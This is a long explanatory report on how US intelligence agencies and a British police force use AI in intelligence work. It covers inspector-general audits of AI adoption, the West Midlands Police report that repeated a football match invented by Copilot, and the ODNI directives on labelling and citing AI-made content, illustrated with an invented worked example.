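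### The Defense Intelligence Agency and NGA

*Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2024), a one-paragraph summary from the Defense Intelligence Agency's Office of the Inspector General, describes an audit meant to determine how far the agency's efforts to adopt secure and reliable AI had "improved intelligence collection and analysis". This is a more useful question than most, but answering it properly would require comparing the agency's work with and without AI. The auditors issued their final report on 20 December 2024 with ten recommendations. The summary does not include the recommendations or say how the auditors measured improvement.

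More is public about NGA, which builds Maven's image detectors. The NGA Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that the agency had followed ODNI's ethics principles but had no complete inventory of its AI for collection and analysis. The auditors warned that without one, different parts of NGA could duplicate each other's work. The agency had also sent ODNI incomplete answers to an annual survey of its AI projects. The auditors said these gaps made it harder for NGA to assess whether its existing projects were effective.

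NGA fixed both problems fairly quickly, at least formally. The inspector general closed the recommendation on the inventory in March 2025. The NGA Office of Inspector General (2025) later reported that it had closed the other recommendation because the agency had strengthened its process for answering the survey.

Other NGA reviews show that such records are hard to keep complete. In an October 2024 information security evaluation, evaluators told Maven's managers to add missing details about their equipment to the agency's database. Less than a year later, auditors found unauthorised software on NGA's networks. They did not say that any of it was AI, but a list of approved AI tools would be little help against programs installed without approval.

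### The NSA and Maven evaluations

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General began examining AI in intelligence before Congress ordered the audits. In August 2020 the office announced an evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications and other signals. It stopped that work and restarted it jointly with the NSA's inspector general in August 2021.

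The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is classified, although the page announcing it also refers to a copy in the department's freedom-of-information reading room. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) includes an unclassified summary. The evaluators found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI but needed a better inventory of its AI, better requirements for documenting AI tools, and better communication of those requirements to staff. Two of the three recommendations went to the NSA and the other to the Defense Department.

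Poor documentation can directly affect an analyst's judgment. NSA officials have said publicly that the agency uses AI to summarise raw intelligence, identify speakers and transcribe speech, according to the ACLU's (2024) request for the agency's records on AI. Suppose a program identifies a particular general as the speaker of a threat in a noisy intercepted recording. An analyst who knows that the developers tested the program only on clear recordings can ask a linguist to listen to this one. Without that information, the analyst has little reason to treat the identification differently from one based on a clear recording.

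The inspectors general of the Defense Department and NGA announced in September 2024 that they would jointly evaluate how effectively NGA had made Maven part of its own work and supplied it to the military. They first expected to finish in July 2025, then in January 2026. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026) came out on 10 February, 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025.) The report and its single recommendation are classified.

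A single recommendation could mean that the evaluators found little wrong or found one large problem. The word "effectively" is just as ambiguous, because evaluators could measure effectiveness by detection rates, speed or how many commands had received the software.

### What held the agencies back

The obstacles in the three fuller audits fall into five groups. Money and staff came up everywhere, while testing received the least attention.

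| | FBI | DEA office | Energy | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | AI directive took 21 months to draft and publish | Draft guidelines waiting for a White House memorandum | No AI policy of its own | No AI policy of its own |
| **Staff** | Low pay, failed background checks, few promotions for non-agents | Had not tried to hire AI specialists | Too few people with AI expertise | Nobody trained to evaluate AI code |
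| **Money** | No research budget for trying new tools | Agency-wide tools took priority | Too little in the 2025 budget | Request left out of the 2025 budget |
| **Data and systems** | Outdated systems, three levels of classification | Outdated systems, three levels of classification | Outdated systems | Move to cloud computing unfinished |
| **Testing** | Vendors not obliged to get independent tests | Another agency vetted the tool | No test results reported | No AI to test |

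Several of these obstacles also make testing harder. FBI staff said that without a research budget they could hardly justify spending scarce money on unproven technology. An agency in that position may buy only what others already use and rely on those users' tests. Treasury's office needed people who could evaluate AI code before it could judge a vendor's claims for itself. More money for adoption won't necessarily improve testing, because an agency could spend it all on licences.

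The FBI, NGA and NSA all had incomplete inventories of their AI. An agency needs an inventory first, because it can't retest a program it doesn't know it has. The inventories would be more useful to analysts if they also recorded when each program was last tested, on what material, and how often it was wrong. NGA's auditors suggested adding information about contracts and grants, which would help managers control spending.

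### Whether anyone tested accuracy or reliance

The Justice, Energy and Treasury reports contain no test of whether a program's output was right, or of whether analysts accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The auditors interviewed officials and read laws, policies and other documents. Treasury's auditors said they relied mainly on testimony. Those methods can establish whether a report reached Congress on time, but they can't find errors that nobody noticed.

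In the auditors' defence, Congress had asked them about progress and barriers, and Treasury had nothing to test. But the DEA's summariser and the programs that Energy's office borrowed were already in use. An auditor could have done a basic check without much difficulty by asking someone who reads the original languages to look for serious mistakes in 100 of the DEA tool's summaries.

Even if a random sample of 100 summaries had contained no serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the office later used a similar program for all of its 800 monthly products, a 3% rate would mean 24 products with serious errors each month. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take a sample of about 300 with no serious errors.

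Testing analysts' reliance on a program would take more work. Auditors could plant mistakes in a training exercise, or look through old files for cases where an analyst rejected a program's output and later events showed whether the analyst was right.

The three reports mention trust as a goal, in the titles of the government orders they cite, such as one on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. None reports that staff trusted a program too much or too little. Energy's recommendation on training comes closest to addressing this, because it covers the AI programs running on the office's systems. Officials who learn how a particular program fails are better placed to judge its output than those who get only a general introduction to AI.

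The FBI seems to need the more specific kind of training. When ODNI asked about gaps in its skills, the FBI cited a lack of technical understanding of how generative AI and deep learning applied to its mission. In a draft report to Congress, it also acknowledged that ensuring AI systems do their tasks accurately was difficult. The Justice auditors relayed both statements, but their recommendations to the FBI concern its needs assessment, its purchasing authority and the overdue report, all of which it could address without measuring error rates.

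The classified reports may contain better evidence. Auditors at the Defense Intelligence Agency set out to learn whether AI had improved analysis, and the Maven evaluators could have compared detections with images that people had checked. If the auditors found an answer or the evaluators made that comparison, policymakers with the right clearances know more about these tools than has been made public.

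### The 2026 follow-up

On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened another review to find out what has happened to open recommendations from five earlier reports. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a two-page memorandum, describes the review.

| Earlier report | Date | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense intelligence agencies' use of human language technology | August 2023 | Yes |
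| The digital office's governance and acquisition of AI | November 2024 | No |
| Quantum technologies | September 2025 | No |
| Quantum technologies | January 2026 | No |
| NGA's integration of Maven | February 2026 | Yes |

The report on human language technology, which normally means software for transcribing and translating speech and text, may matter most to ordinary analysts, who often can't check a translation themselves. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) found that some of the office's work was overdue. That report has become more relevant since March 2026, when the office took over all oversight of the Maven Smart System.

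A follow-up of this kind normally checks whether an agency did what it agreed to do. A recommendation to write a policy is closed once the policy is written, even if analysts don't read it. The follow-up could reveal a great deal if the classified recommendation on Maven was to measure the detectors' error rates in each type of terrain. The evaluators can revise their objective as they go, and they plan to work at NGA as well as at the Pentagon.

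A different review may eventually be more informative about analysis itself. In March 2025, the Intelligence Community's inspector general was still reviewing whether agencies comply with analytic tradecraft standards. The project's number indicates that it dates from 2022. The inspector general's staff were short of resources and had delayed or deferred all discretionary work. If they sample recent reports, they could check whether analysts described the reliability of any AI they used as carefully as they described their human sources.

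## The false football match in a British police intelligence report

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, wrote an intelligence report on the risks of an upcoming football match. The report cited an earlier match that never took place. The false claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web and write answers. None of the published American audits describes an AI tool's mistake reaching an intelligence report.

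### From a Copilot search to a council meeting

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group that included police, council officials and councillors advised Birmingham City Council on the arrangements. For an event like this, British police appoint a gold commander to set the strategy, a silver commander to plan how to carry it out, and bronze commanders to run parts of the operation, such as intelligence.

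On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The silver commander received the results by email that day, according to a letter from the force that UK Parliament published. The force's early plans still assumed that Maccabi's fans would attend.

Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, described the force's change of position in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary. On 1 October the force held a video call with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. After the call and a review of official Dutch reports, the force no longer wanted the fans to come.

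The silver commander briefed the advisory group on 7 October, and Cooke found nothing materially wrong with what he said. The group's chair then asked for clearer reasons for excluding the fans. On 10 October the gold commander replied with a letter containing false claims about Amsterdam. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi should get no tickets.

The prime minister publicly called this the wrong decision, and the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October. Its chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". In his written report for that meeting, the silver commander said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. He had received the Copilot results nearly seven weeks earlier.

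### The checks that failed

Some of the report's contents never went through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The silver commander still had approval from the most senior level of the force. A national football policing unit had reviewed the force's intelligence, but its review is dated 21 October, two days before the report.

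The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticised the advisory group for not challenging the force's account of what happened in Amsterdam, since the events were on public record. The area's elected police and crime commissioner, whose job is to hold the force to account, did little better. He told the committee on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the force.

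### Two wrong explanations to Parliament

Someone leaked the silver commander's report, and in late November The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the committee on 1 December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping", or collecting material from social media. When an MP asked whether the force had pasted in the result of an AI search, Guildford denied it, The JC reported.

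He gave a different explanation at a second hearing on 6 January 2026, transcribed in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that the claim came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Football officers across the country share a system that holds reports on earlier matches. According to testimony quoted by JOE, officers found nothing relevant there and turned to Google.

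Cooke's inspection revealed the true source when someone from the force told his inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford said he learned this on 9 January. He wrote to the committee three days later to correct his evidence and offered a "profound apology", Radio Royal reported.

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the second hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and the MPs thought he should have found out after they asked him about AI in December. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, which may help explain why he was so sure that his force did not use AI.

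### Seven more errors

Cooke's inspectors interviewed 20 people and received about 200 documents. His letter lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, some of which had already appeared in the gold commander's letter.

| The force's claim | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
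| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
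| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. The pattern of errors supports him. The seven errors other than the West Ham claim all made the disorder or the fans look worse than the evidence did. If careless mistakes were equally likely to exaggerate or understate, the chance that all seven would exaggerate would be 1 in 128. This figure is rough because the mistakes may share a source and Cooke listed only some of those he found.

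He saw no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent, and attributed the force's one-sided public statements to carelessness. The MPs agreed about confirmation bias, but also wrote that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban. Jewish News' *West Midlands Police ‘fabricated evidence’ to ban Maccabi supporters* relays a report in The Times about leaked minutes that support the MPs' view. In the minutes, an officer based the force's early support for a ban on "my professional judgment" and "the absence of intelligence".

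The West Ham claim fits this pattern less well and looks more like simple automation bias. The sentence Cooke quotes mentions no trouble at the match, so it gave little support to a ban.

### What Copilot caused and what people caused

Copilot invented the match. Neither Cooke's letter nor the committee's report quotes the intelligence manager's question or Copilot's answer, so it isn't clear whether the answer included a link that someone could have opened.

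Copilot's part in the other errors is harder to establish. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but did not identify all of them. At least one error may have been human. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers during the video call, but about an Israel match in Paris. Guildford later described the figure as a "professional assumption".

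Nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch commanders said, because the force did not record the call and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The Copilot search was easier to trace because the force could date it and show who received the results.

Some accounts blame Copilot too much for the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents. According to its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, the force used Copilot to draft the report, and false information in the report led to the ban. But the silver commander prepared the report, and the group had first advised the ban eight days before receiving it. He had received the West Ham claim while the force was still planning to admit the fans, so that claim alone evidently did not change the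 plan.

Copilot more plausibly influenced the decision through the claims about Amsterdam. The committee found that some information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October came from an AI search, and the group received that letter before it advised the ban. The force's view of Amsterdam was also the "tipping point" in its own decision. Cooke thought the force's commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation.

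The force might well have recommended a ban without Copilot. It had high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including calls for people to "arm themselves", and it had dealt with significant disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023.

People were responsible for letting the false claims through, wherever the claims came from. When the committee presented its findings to the House of Commons in February, it said it was extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

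### A check that takes two minutes

The West Ham claim included the names of two clubs, a competition and a date, so anyone in the force could have checked it against a published list of West Ham's results. This would have taken about two minutes and needed no special access.

When officers searched the national system and found nothing, they could also have taken this as evidence that there had been no match. If an Israeli club had played in England on 9 November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack, the police would almost certainly have written reports about it. Even someone who believed the claim had a good reason to telephone the force that would have policed the match and ask how it had managed the fans, and that call would have exposed the mistake in about ten minutes.

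The other errors would have taken only a little longer to find. The force already had the official Dutch reports, which confirm that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Someone could also have compared the force's own documents, which gave the number of Dutch officers as 2,000 in the gold commander's letter and 5,000 in the silver commander's report. Sending the draft to the Dutch commanders for correction might have taken a day or two.

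Guildford said the report was eight or nine pages long. If it contained 50 factual claims and each took ten minutes to check, one person could have checked them all in a little over eight hours. The force had about a week between the group's meetings on 16 and 24 October.

American tradecraft standards require reports to describe their sources, and such a description would have made the check more likely. If the claim had been labelled "Copilot search, not verified", the advisory group would have known what to ask. Instead, its members had reason to assume that the police had a record of the match.

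### How police intelligence differs

National intelligence analysts normally write for someone else who makes the decision. In Birmingham, the silver commander planned the operation, argued for the force's preferred option and wrote the report that supported it. Cooke thought people within the force should have done more to challenge such an exceptional recommendation. An analyst with no part in the plan would have been better placed to do so.

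The standards differ too. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes guidance called authorised professional practice, which Cooke cites on record keeping and on when to declare a critical incident. In his letter, he compares individual claims with the evidence rather than scoring the report against a list of analytic standards, as ODNI's evaluators do under ICD 203. Checking claims this way is slower, but it can show whether a report is true as well as whether it is well made.

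Reviews of police intelligence can also be much faster and more open than those at the CIA or the Pentagon. The Home Secretary asked Cooke on 27 November to examine the force's intelligence quickly, and the government published his list of errors seven weeks later. The CIA waited more than eight years to review its work on the Russia assessment, and the Pentagon's evaluation of Maven is still classified. APCC's *HMICFRS review of police handling of intelligence during 2024 disorder* describes another public review by the same inspectorate, about the disorder in English towns and cities in summer 2024.

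Outsiders could help find the errors because the report dealt with public events. A newspaper reporter with a leaked copy could ask the Dutch police whether it was right. If a language model invented a private meeting between two foreign generals and the claim reached a secret assessment, a reporter would not have the document or anyone to ask about it.

### Consequences for the force and for policy

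Guildford retired in mid-January, saying the "political and media frenzy" around him had become harmful to the force, according to Jacques (2026), in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, opened an investigation the same month.

In August IOPC (2026) announced that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. Investigators are examining whether Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. They allege that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers face investigation for possible misconduct. None of this is proven, and the IOPC says that its notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

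The inspectorate's final report proposed rules on AI, which Cooke's January letter had not done. Police Professional summarised the report on 4 September in *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The report recommended that the College of Policing update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and that chief constables introduce robust quality checks for intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. It also called for new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026, under which members would declare any use of AI and a person would always verify the output.

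Concern about accuracy had already spread beyond intelligence work. In June, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026).

West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban may change little by itself, because the intelligence manager who used Copilot was already not authorised to do so. A rule requiring staff to declare AI use has the same weakness, since it relies on them to admit it. It would be safer to check the facts in every such report, whether or not AI use is declared.

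## US rules on AI-made content in intelligence reports

West Midlands Police responded to the false football match by barring AI from similar work, but American intelligence agencies let analysts use AI under rules from ODNI. The main one is the directive ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. One of its stated aims is to "accelerate and increase" the adoption of AI.

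### Responsibility and the power to reject an answer

Under ICD 505, intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI, including any false AI summary they pass on. They must also understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with.

"Personnel" could mean the analyst who used the tool, the manager who approved the report or the official who bought the software. ODNI leaves that decision to the agencies, which must have a process for identifying who is accountable when AI gives an inaccurate or unexpected answer. Agencies must also tell users how to report poor performance.

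ODNI also requires that personnel be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings "when appropriate", but it doesn't require them to do so. The Israeli officers who said they approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds could presumably have rejected any of them. The requirement sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't guarantee access to the evidence behind an output. It also covers only intelligence personnel, so a policymaker who doubts an AI-made finding can ask questions, as with any report, but gains no new right to challenge it.

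### Telling the reader

Agencies must tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when intelligence data was "produced or substantially influenced" by AI. The "machine-generated GEOINT" border on NGA's automated reports is one way to do this.

ODNI does not define "data" or "substantially influenced". A list of aircraft from an image detector is plainly data. It is less obvious whether a finished assessment is, but there would be little point in labelling the detector's list and not the report an analyst writes from it. The meaning of "substantially influenced" is harder to settle, and it matters most when a person has edited a model's draft.

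An agency may leave out the notice if operational or security considerations, or the need to protect sources and methods, "prevent" it. For example, a notice on a translated intercept might reveal to a foreign partner that the United States has software for a rare dialect. "Prevent" is a fairly strict word, so an agency could not honestly use the exception just because a notice was embarrassing. But ODNI doesn't name an official who must approve the omission, and the clause doesn't require anyone to record it. A reader who sees no notice therefore can't tell whether the authors worked without AI or the agency left the notice out.

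### Audits, the model registry and traceability

Agencies must periodically audit their AI for performance and compliance with the rules, and their own staff must be able to verify the results. Agencies must also test for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals they choose. These tests could catch a program that gets worse because its subject matter has changed. However, ODNI sets no pass mark, and each agency audits itself.

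The directive also provides for a registry of AI models, searchable by staff across the intelligence community, and separate registries for models that agencies are allowed to conceal. The community's chief AI officer decides what each entry contains. Like the agencies' own inventories, the registry will help analysts most if it includes test results. Agencies don't have to register their models until the chief AI officer has designated the registry.

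Agencies must keep AI inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". Tracing is practicable when a program retrieves documents and links each statement to one of them, but usually not when a language model answers from its training, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence to a particular document. An analyst should therefore treat a statement without a link as a lead to investigate.

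ODNI also wants agencies to design AI so that analysts can comply with the analytic standards in ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206. ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, normally requires sourcing information in every version of a covered report that an agency sends out. Analysts can provide it through citations, descriptions of individual sources and a summary of the sourcing as a whole. These duties apply whether a person or a model drafted the report, so if a model writes "likely", the word must still have its ICD 203 meaning and the analyst must be able to defend it.

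### Exceptions and waivers

Most of ICD 505 does not apply to AI that is free to the public, if an agency uses it on the same terms as everyone else, has not modified it, and follows the law and its own policies. If two analysts put the same question to the free and paid versions of a chatbot, only the one who used the paid version would come under the clause on telling recipients. An analyst who used the free version against agency policy would also lose the exemption, but might not comply with the clause.

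A second exception covers programs that an agency is only testing before deciding whether to buy them. A third is for agencies within a larger department, such as Treasury's intelligence office. The directive doesn't cover software that the department supplies to them if they don't use it for intelligence and it doesn't run on intelligence networks.

Agencies can also waive the minimum practices for managing AI risk, but not the clauses on responsibility, notice or the ability to reject outputs. They must report each waiver within three days to the community's chief AI officer, who must make it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026 by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, even the bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson,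 2026).

### Citing a chatbot

Most of ICD 505 may not apply to a free chatbot, but an analyst who cites its answer in a report still has to describe it. ODNI's citation standard for open sources, ICS 206-01, covers publicly and commercially available information and the intelligence that analysts derive from it. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed the standard on 2 December 2024 to replace a non-public one from 2017. According to MeriTalk, it applies to reports that mix open and secret sources as well as to purely open-source reports.

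The 2017 version did not mention AI. The new one treats an AI tool as a source, writes Pangea Research, in a guide to the standard for practitioners. The guide compares a model to a human informant: its training data determine what it can know, its accuracy rate shows how reliable it is, and its known faults are its limitations. A checklist by Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, lists what to document:

- the name of the tool
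- performance figures, such as precision
- the origin of the training data
- the model's version and relevant settings

Every source also needs a descriptor, a short account of what makes it more or less credible. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for a company that sells open-source tools, quotes ODNI's example for generative AI. The example names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader could reuse the prompt, but the example doesn't show whether anyone opened the articles the platform cited.

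That check matters because a claim can be false even with a perfect citation of the chatbot. West Midlands Police could have recorded Copilot's version and the exact question and still cited a match against West Ham that never took place. The comparison with an informant is also imperfect, since an informant may have seen something happen, while a chatbot that searches the web only repeats other people's accounts. ODNI's rule for data brokers fits this case better. Under that rule, when a provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it (Pangea Research).

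Suppose an analyst wants to know when a new pier at Tarsk, an invented port, will be ready for large warships. The analyst gives a language model 14 local newspaper articles and asks for a short paragraph. A source note for the model might read:

> ModelABC version 4.1 generated this draft on an agency network on 12 November 2026, using default settings. The prompt was "Using only these 14 articles, draft a short paragraph on when the new pier at Tarsk will be ready for large warships. Cite an article for each statement." The developer has not disclosed the training data. In an agency test of 200 drafts based on news in this language, 6 contained a serious factual error. An analyst compared this draft with the three articles it cites.

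The newspaper needs a separate note:

> The *Tarsk Courier* is a local daily that depends heavily on official statements. Its article of 3 November 2026 quotes only the port authority. Two other newspapers reprinted it.

Full citations would add details such as the article's author, title and web address, and a classification marking. The last sentence of the first note is the most useful to a reader because the comparison with the articles is evidence about this particular draft, while the 3% error rate describes the model's drafts in general. The sentence also shows that the analyst did not check the other 11 articles. Reading three articles can expose a false statement, but the analyst would miss a steel shortage reported only in one of the others.

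If a rapidly changing source helped shape a report's conclusions, analysts must keep a record of it for at least a year after the report comes out. A chatbot's answer should probably count as such a source, because the same prompt can produce different text the next day. The safest practice is to save the answer itself rather than only the prompt.

The standard's detailed instructions on AI tools don't clearly apply to a model that summarises secret intercepts, because ODNI wrote the standard for public and commercial information. ICD 206 still requires the analyst to cite the intercepts. More guidance may follow, since ODNI's open-source executive, Jason Barrett, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

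### What is in force in December 2026

The directives have changed little. After President Donald Trump took office, ODNI removed references to its diversity office from ICD 505 but left the clauses on AI-made content unchanged. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included all the rules discussed here, with a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The dates below come from the Federation of American Scientists' separate list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, as it stood in July, and from the memorandums and the law themselves.

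| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203, analytic standards | 2 January 2015 | Still listed in July 2026 |
| ICD 206, sourcing | 22 January 2015 | Still listed in July 2026 |
| ICS 206-01, open-source citations | 2 December 2024 | Still listed in July 2026 |
| ICD 505, AI | 17 January 2025 | Still listed in July 2026 |
| President Biden's memorandum on AI | 24 October 2024 | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
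| President Trump's memorandum on AI | 5 June 2026 | In force |
| Fiscal 2026 intelligence law | 18 December 2025 | In force |

The larger change was to the presidential policy behind ICD 505. Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, set up frameworks for governing AI in national security, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", requires rigorous testing, and holds agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties and privacy law.

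Two experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*) describe the memo as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions. One of them, Michael Horowitz, helped run the nine-country experiment on identifying aircraft. The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

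ICD 505 probably did not end with NSM-25. ODNI issued the directive under statutes and an older executive order, and Congress requires the director to maintain policies of this kind. Trump also told agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which implies that existing ones continue until then. A weaker argument holds that ICD 505 is itself "associated guidance" and ended with NSM-25, because ODNI wrote that the directive advances that memorandum's goals.

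Parts of ICD 505 refer to NSM-25, a policy that no longer exists. Agencies must assess the impact of their AI "consistent with" NSM-25, and ODNI's risk framework must include the minimum practices from NSM-25 and its companion document. Free public tools may be the most affected, because the section on that framework is the only part of the directive that applies to them. If ODNI had already written the practices into its own framework, agencies may still be following it. The clauses on responsibility, notice, audits and traceability don't depend on NSM-25.

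Trump's memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. Agencies must then revise their own rules. Standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations were due a month later. The memorandum doesn't mention labels for AI-made intelligence, so a revised ICD 505 could keep, narrow or drop its labeling clause. That decision would fall to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

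Congress has meanwhile added duties that a presidential memorandum can't remove. The fiscal 2026 law amended a section of the U.S. Code, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. That section already required minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to retrain or retire them. Under the amended section and related provisions:

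- Every agency must track and evaluate the performance of its AI, whether it bought the program or built it.
- The community's chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and object detection.
- ODNI's AI policies must apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems.
- Officials must identify by 18 December 2026 which AI systems other agencies could easily reuse, and agencies must adopt policies to promote sharing them.
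- ODNI must write rules for removing the Chinese company DeepSeek's application from intelligence systems, with exceptions for research and national security.

The first two provisions could supply the error rate that a good source note needs. The invented agency in the Tarsk example could give the figure "6 in 200" only because it had tested drafts based on news in the right language. The law does not require agencies to give readers such figures, but an analyst who can look one up has little excuse for leaving it out.

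### One paragraph under the rules

The model in the Tarsk example writes:

> The new pier at Tarsk will likely be ready for large warships by March 2027. Three local newspapers report that construction is ahead of schedule.

The analyst reads the three articles in the original language and finds that two reprint the third, which quotes only the port authority. The model has presented one source as three, as the Iraq estimate did in effect with Curveball. The analyst reports the mistake to the people who maintain the model, and rewrites the paragraph:

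> There is a roughly even chance that the new pier at Tarsk will be ready for large warships by March 2027. The only source for the schedule is the port authority, which has an interest in appearing efficient. The authority may instead want the pier for container ships.

The new version lowers the probability from 55–80% to 45–55%, describes the source's motive, and mentions an alternative, as ICD 203 requires. The next table lists what the analyst and the agency should keep.

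| Record | Rule | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper article and a description of its quality | ICD 206 and ICS 206-01 | Required |
| The model's name, version and prompt | ICS 206-01 | Required for open-source work |
| A copy of any rapidly changing source | ICS 206-01 | At least a year, if it shaped the conclusions |
| The model's registry entry | ICD 505 | Required once a registry exists |
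| Links between the draft and the articles | ICD 505 | As far as practicable |
| The model's unedited draft | ICD 505 | Unclear |
| The analyst's changes and the reasons for them | None in ICD 505 | Good practice |

The traceability clause could require the agency to keep the unedited draft, since it is an AI output, but ODNI doesn't mention drafts. Investigators would want the draft, just as the CIA's reviewers needed to know what was in the first draft of the Russia assessment.

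If the model has processed top secret reports and could reveal them, its output is top secret by default under ICD 505, even when all 14 articles are public. The analyst can apply a lower marking only if existing classification guidance supports it. Until the marking is lowered, the analyst can't ask a local expert without a clearance to check the paragraph.

Whether the reader must get a notice depends on what "substantially influenced" means, and at least three tests are possible. One is to count the words that come straight from the model's draft, which make up 14 of the 47 words in the final paragraph, or 30%. This test is easy to apply, but an analyst can get around it by rephrasing every sentence and keeping the conclusion.

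A better test is whether the model affected the judgment, but nobody can observe what the analyst would have written without it. An analyst who starts from a draft that says "likely" may lower it only to "roughly even chance", when the articles alone would have led them to "unlikely". To find out, the agency would need the analyst to write down a probability before seeing the draft.

The third test is what the model did. Here it chose which articles to cite and wrote the first draft of the judgment, so the agency should tell the reader. It would not need to disclose that a model had corrected the spelling. If a search program picks 14 articles out of 400 and the analyst never looks at the rest, the agency should disclose that, even though none of the program's words appear in the report.

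If applied broadly, the third test could require a label on almost every report, and readers would soon ignore the labels. A notice describing how the text was produced would be harder to ignore than a watermark. For Tarsk, the notice could read: "A language model drafted this paragraph from 14 newspaper articles. An analyst checked the three cited articles and lowered the probability."

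## The CIA's AI-written report and how such reports can be checked

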